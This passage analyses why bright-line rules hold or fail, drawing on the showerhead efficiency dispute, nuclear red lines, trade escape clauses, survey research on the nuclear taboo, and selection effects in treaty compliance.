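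The 2025 repeal followed an order from President Trump, who complained of an "Obama-Biden war on showers" (Federal Register). The department skipped public comment, saying the order left it no choice (Federal Register (2025)). But the repeal may have had very little legal effect. The statute defines a showerhead as "any showerhead", apart from safety showers, and in 2011 the department had found that those words clearly covered a unit with several nozzles. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *AWE Opposes “Shower Act” Aimed at Weakening Efficiency Standard* (2026) argues that such a unit is still illegal if it exceeds 2.5 gallons in total. If so, companies can sell one that exceeds the limit only while the department does not enforce the law.

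In *Saving Homeowners from Overregulation with Exceptional Rinsing Act* (2025), the majority on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce argued the opposite, that Congress had always meant the limit to apply to each showerhead and that the Obama administration had misread it. The committee wanted to settle the definition by statute so that it would stop changing with each president. The House passed the committee's bill in January 2026 by 226 votes to 197, with 11 Democrats in favour (Cama, 2026, *House votes to blunt showerhead efficiency rules*). The Senate received it two days later and had taken no further action by June, according to Congress Docket's *SHOWER Act*.

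Manufacturers opposed the 2020 definition of “showerhead” and supported its repeal, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Bill to Redefine “Showerhead” Wouldn’t Help Consumers* (2026), and few made products that used it.

### Four defects that invite probing

In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller ask which lines a government should draw to stop another from getting nuclear weapons. They identify four defects in red lines that a determined country can exploit.

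- **Arbitrary.** Nothing distinguishes the line from a point just beyond it. A country that may hold 200 kilograms of enriched uranium can try 210.
- **Imprecise.** Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador told American officials that a bomb nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced.
- **Incomplete.** A ban on plants that extract plutonium leaves a country free to enrich uranium instead.
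- **Unverifiable.** A country can assemble a bomb in a workshop that no satellite would notice.

Fixing one defect in a bright line can make another worse. A ban on nuclear tests is precise and fairly easy to check, but it applies only late in a weapons program and can miss some programs entirely, since South Africa built six bombs without testing any. The 1963 test ban treaty is also incomplete, but its negotiators left out underground tests on purpose, so members could test underground legally instead of breaking the treaty.

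Small steps may be less common than Schelling's example of the wading child suggests. Altman's data on territory seized by countries since 1918 include only a few cases of one country taking another's land piece by piece.

A line can also distract from what the other side wants. In 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations to show how far Iran could go in enriching uranium. Iran kept its most sensitive stock below the implied limit, partly by converting some of it into another form, while it installed more centrifuges. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on finding such a line and too little on Iran's goals.

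In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth look at weapons more broadly and find that bans succeed more often when governments consider the weapon horrible and not very useful, the rule is clear, countries can verify each other's compliance, and few countries have to agree. Blinding lasers fit this well, except that the protocol does not provide for verification. But nobody can measure a weapon's usefulness independently of how armies behave, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a weapon they gave up was never worth much.

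### What an exception should cost

A rule with an escape clause can last longer than one without exceptions. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner show why in a model of trade agreements, *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments cannot foresee when an industry will press them for protection, so an escape clause can keep them inside an agreement they would otherwise abandon, provided they have to give something up to use it.

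Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking a tariff promise is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 30 in a crisis, and that keeping the agreement alive is worth 20.

| Price of using the escape clause | Ordinary year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause, since 2 is more than 1 | Uses the clause |
| 10 | Keeps its promise | Uses the clause, gains 30 − 10 = 20, and returns later |
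| 25 | Keeps its promise | Breaks the agreement, since 30 − 20 = 10 is more than 30 − 25 = 5 |

Any price between 2 and 20 works. Setting it is hard because each government knows better than its partners how much pressure it is under.

Barbara Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and found that governments tend to include flexible terms where the future is uncertain. This supports the idea that governments choose escape clauses for a reason, but it does not show that treaties with such clauses last longer. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt came closer in 2008, when they found that countries with working laws against unfairly cheap imports, which provide a kind of escape, were more likely to join the world trade system and to commit to lower tariffs. But the countries that pass such laws may have been keener on trade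 to begin with.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many scholars attribute this to a taboo, meaning that people reject such weapons without weighing the advantages. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans think this way. Participants read a mock news story about a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb in Syria and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill equal numbers of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance was only 45 per cent, about half did.

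In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade, losing 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent when it would kill two million.

These answers seem to reflect a calculation more than a taboo. They do not show what a president would do, since the participants bore no responsibility and had only a minute or two to think. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) also found that people were more reluctant when they were first prompted to consider the laws of war. Still, if public restraint depends on conventional weapons working about as well, the line is weaker than eighty years of non-use suggest.

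### Six features, each with a success and a failure

None of the six proposed features is enough on its own to protect a line. For each one, it is easy to find a line that had it and still failed.

| Feature | Present, and the line held | Present, and the line failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear category | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Landmines, for the five countries that left the ban |
| Outside verification | Military bases in Antarctica, banned in 1959 | Iran's enrichment limit of 2015 |
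| Costly exceptions | American steel tariffs, 2002–03 | American steel tariffs from 2018 |
| Delay before changes | North Korea's first notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 | The waiting period for computer exports |
| No single editor | The air-conditioner standard | The treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| Low value of the forbidden thing | Blinding lasers | Showerheads, in 2020 |

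Verification shows whether a country is keeping a promise but does not make the country want to keep it. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium no further than the agreed limit of 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement anyway in 2018, and a year later Iran openly passed the limit.

The two steel cases suggest that an **expensive exception** works only if no cheaper one is available. In 2002 President Bush raised steel tariffs under a trade rule that let other countries retaliate if he misused it. He lost the case, the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods, and he withdrew his own. In 2018 President Trump also raised steel tariffs, but under a national security exception that the United States said no outside body could review. Other countries retaliated, and the tariffs stayed. It also matters who pays. Companies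 pay the 25 per cent charge on H200 chips to the government that grants the licences, which gives that government a reason to grant more.

Delay helps when someone uses the time. In 1993 North Korea had to give three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American diplomats persuaded it to suspend its withdrawal one day before it took effect. North Korea left ten years later, claiming it had only one day of the old notice left to serve. Congress had months to object to higher limits on computer exports, but most members had no strong wish to.

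When a commitment has **no single editor**, nobody can change its text alone, but one person may still be able to abandon it. A condition the Senate attached in 1988 barred presidents from reinterpreting the missile treaty alone, but President Trump withdrew from it alone in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. The anti-backsliding rule is stronger in this respect, because the Energy Department cannot withdraw from a statute.

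The showerhead line is an odd failure, because companies hardly wanted what the 2020 definition allowed. Even a line that protects something of little value can attract a politician who gains from being seen to cross it.

One pair of cases per feature can show that the feature is not sufficient, but not how much it helps. Measuring the effect would require a large sample, including lines that governments considered but never drew.

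### Lines that few people want to cross

Even a large sample would be misleading if it counted every line that held as a success, because governments had little reason to cross some of them. No country has built a military base in Antarctica in breach of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which lets members inspect each other's stations at any time, but few armies have any use for a base there. Governments have also kept their 1971 promise not to place nuclear weapons on the seabed, but submarines made such weapons largely pointless.

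George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection to research on treaties in 1996. They argued that governments keep most of their agreements partly because most agreements require little more than governments would have done anyway. The same selection can make strict terms look useless. If negotiators insist on inspections mainly where they expect cheating, treaties with inspections may have more violations than treaties without them, even if every inspection helps.

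Better evidence comes from lines that someone tried to cross. The test ban is a fairly good case, because American commanders wanted to study what nuclear explosions did to missiles and radar, and for years they kept a Pacific test site ready in case the treaty collapsed. The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker case, since only a few armies had shown much interest in them. The air-conditioner standard is probably the best of the three. The Bush administration published a lower standard and defended it in court, but manufacturers still had to meet the higher one.
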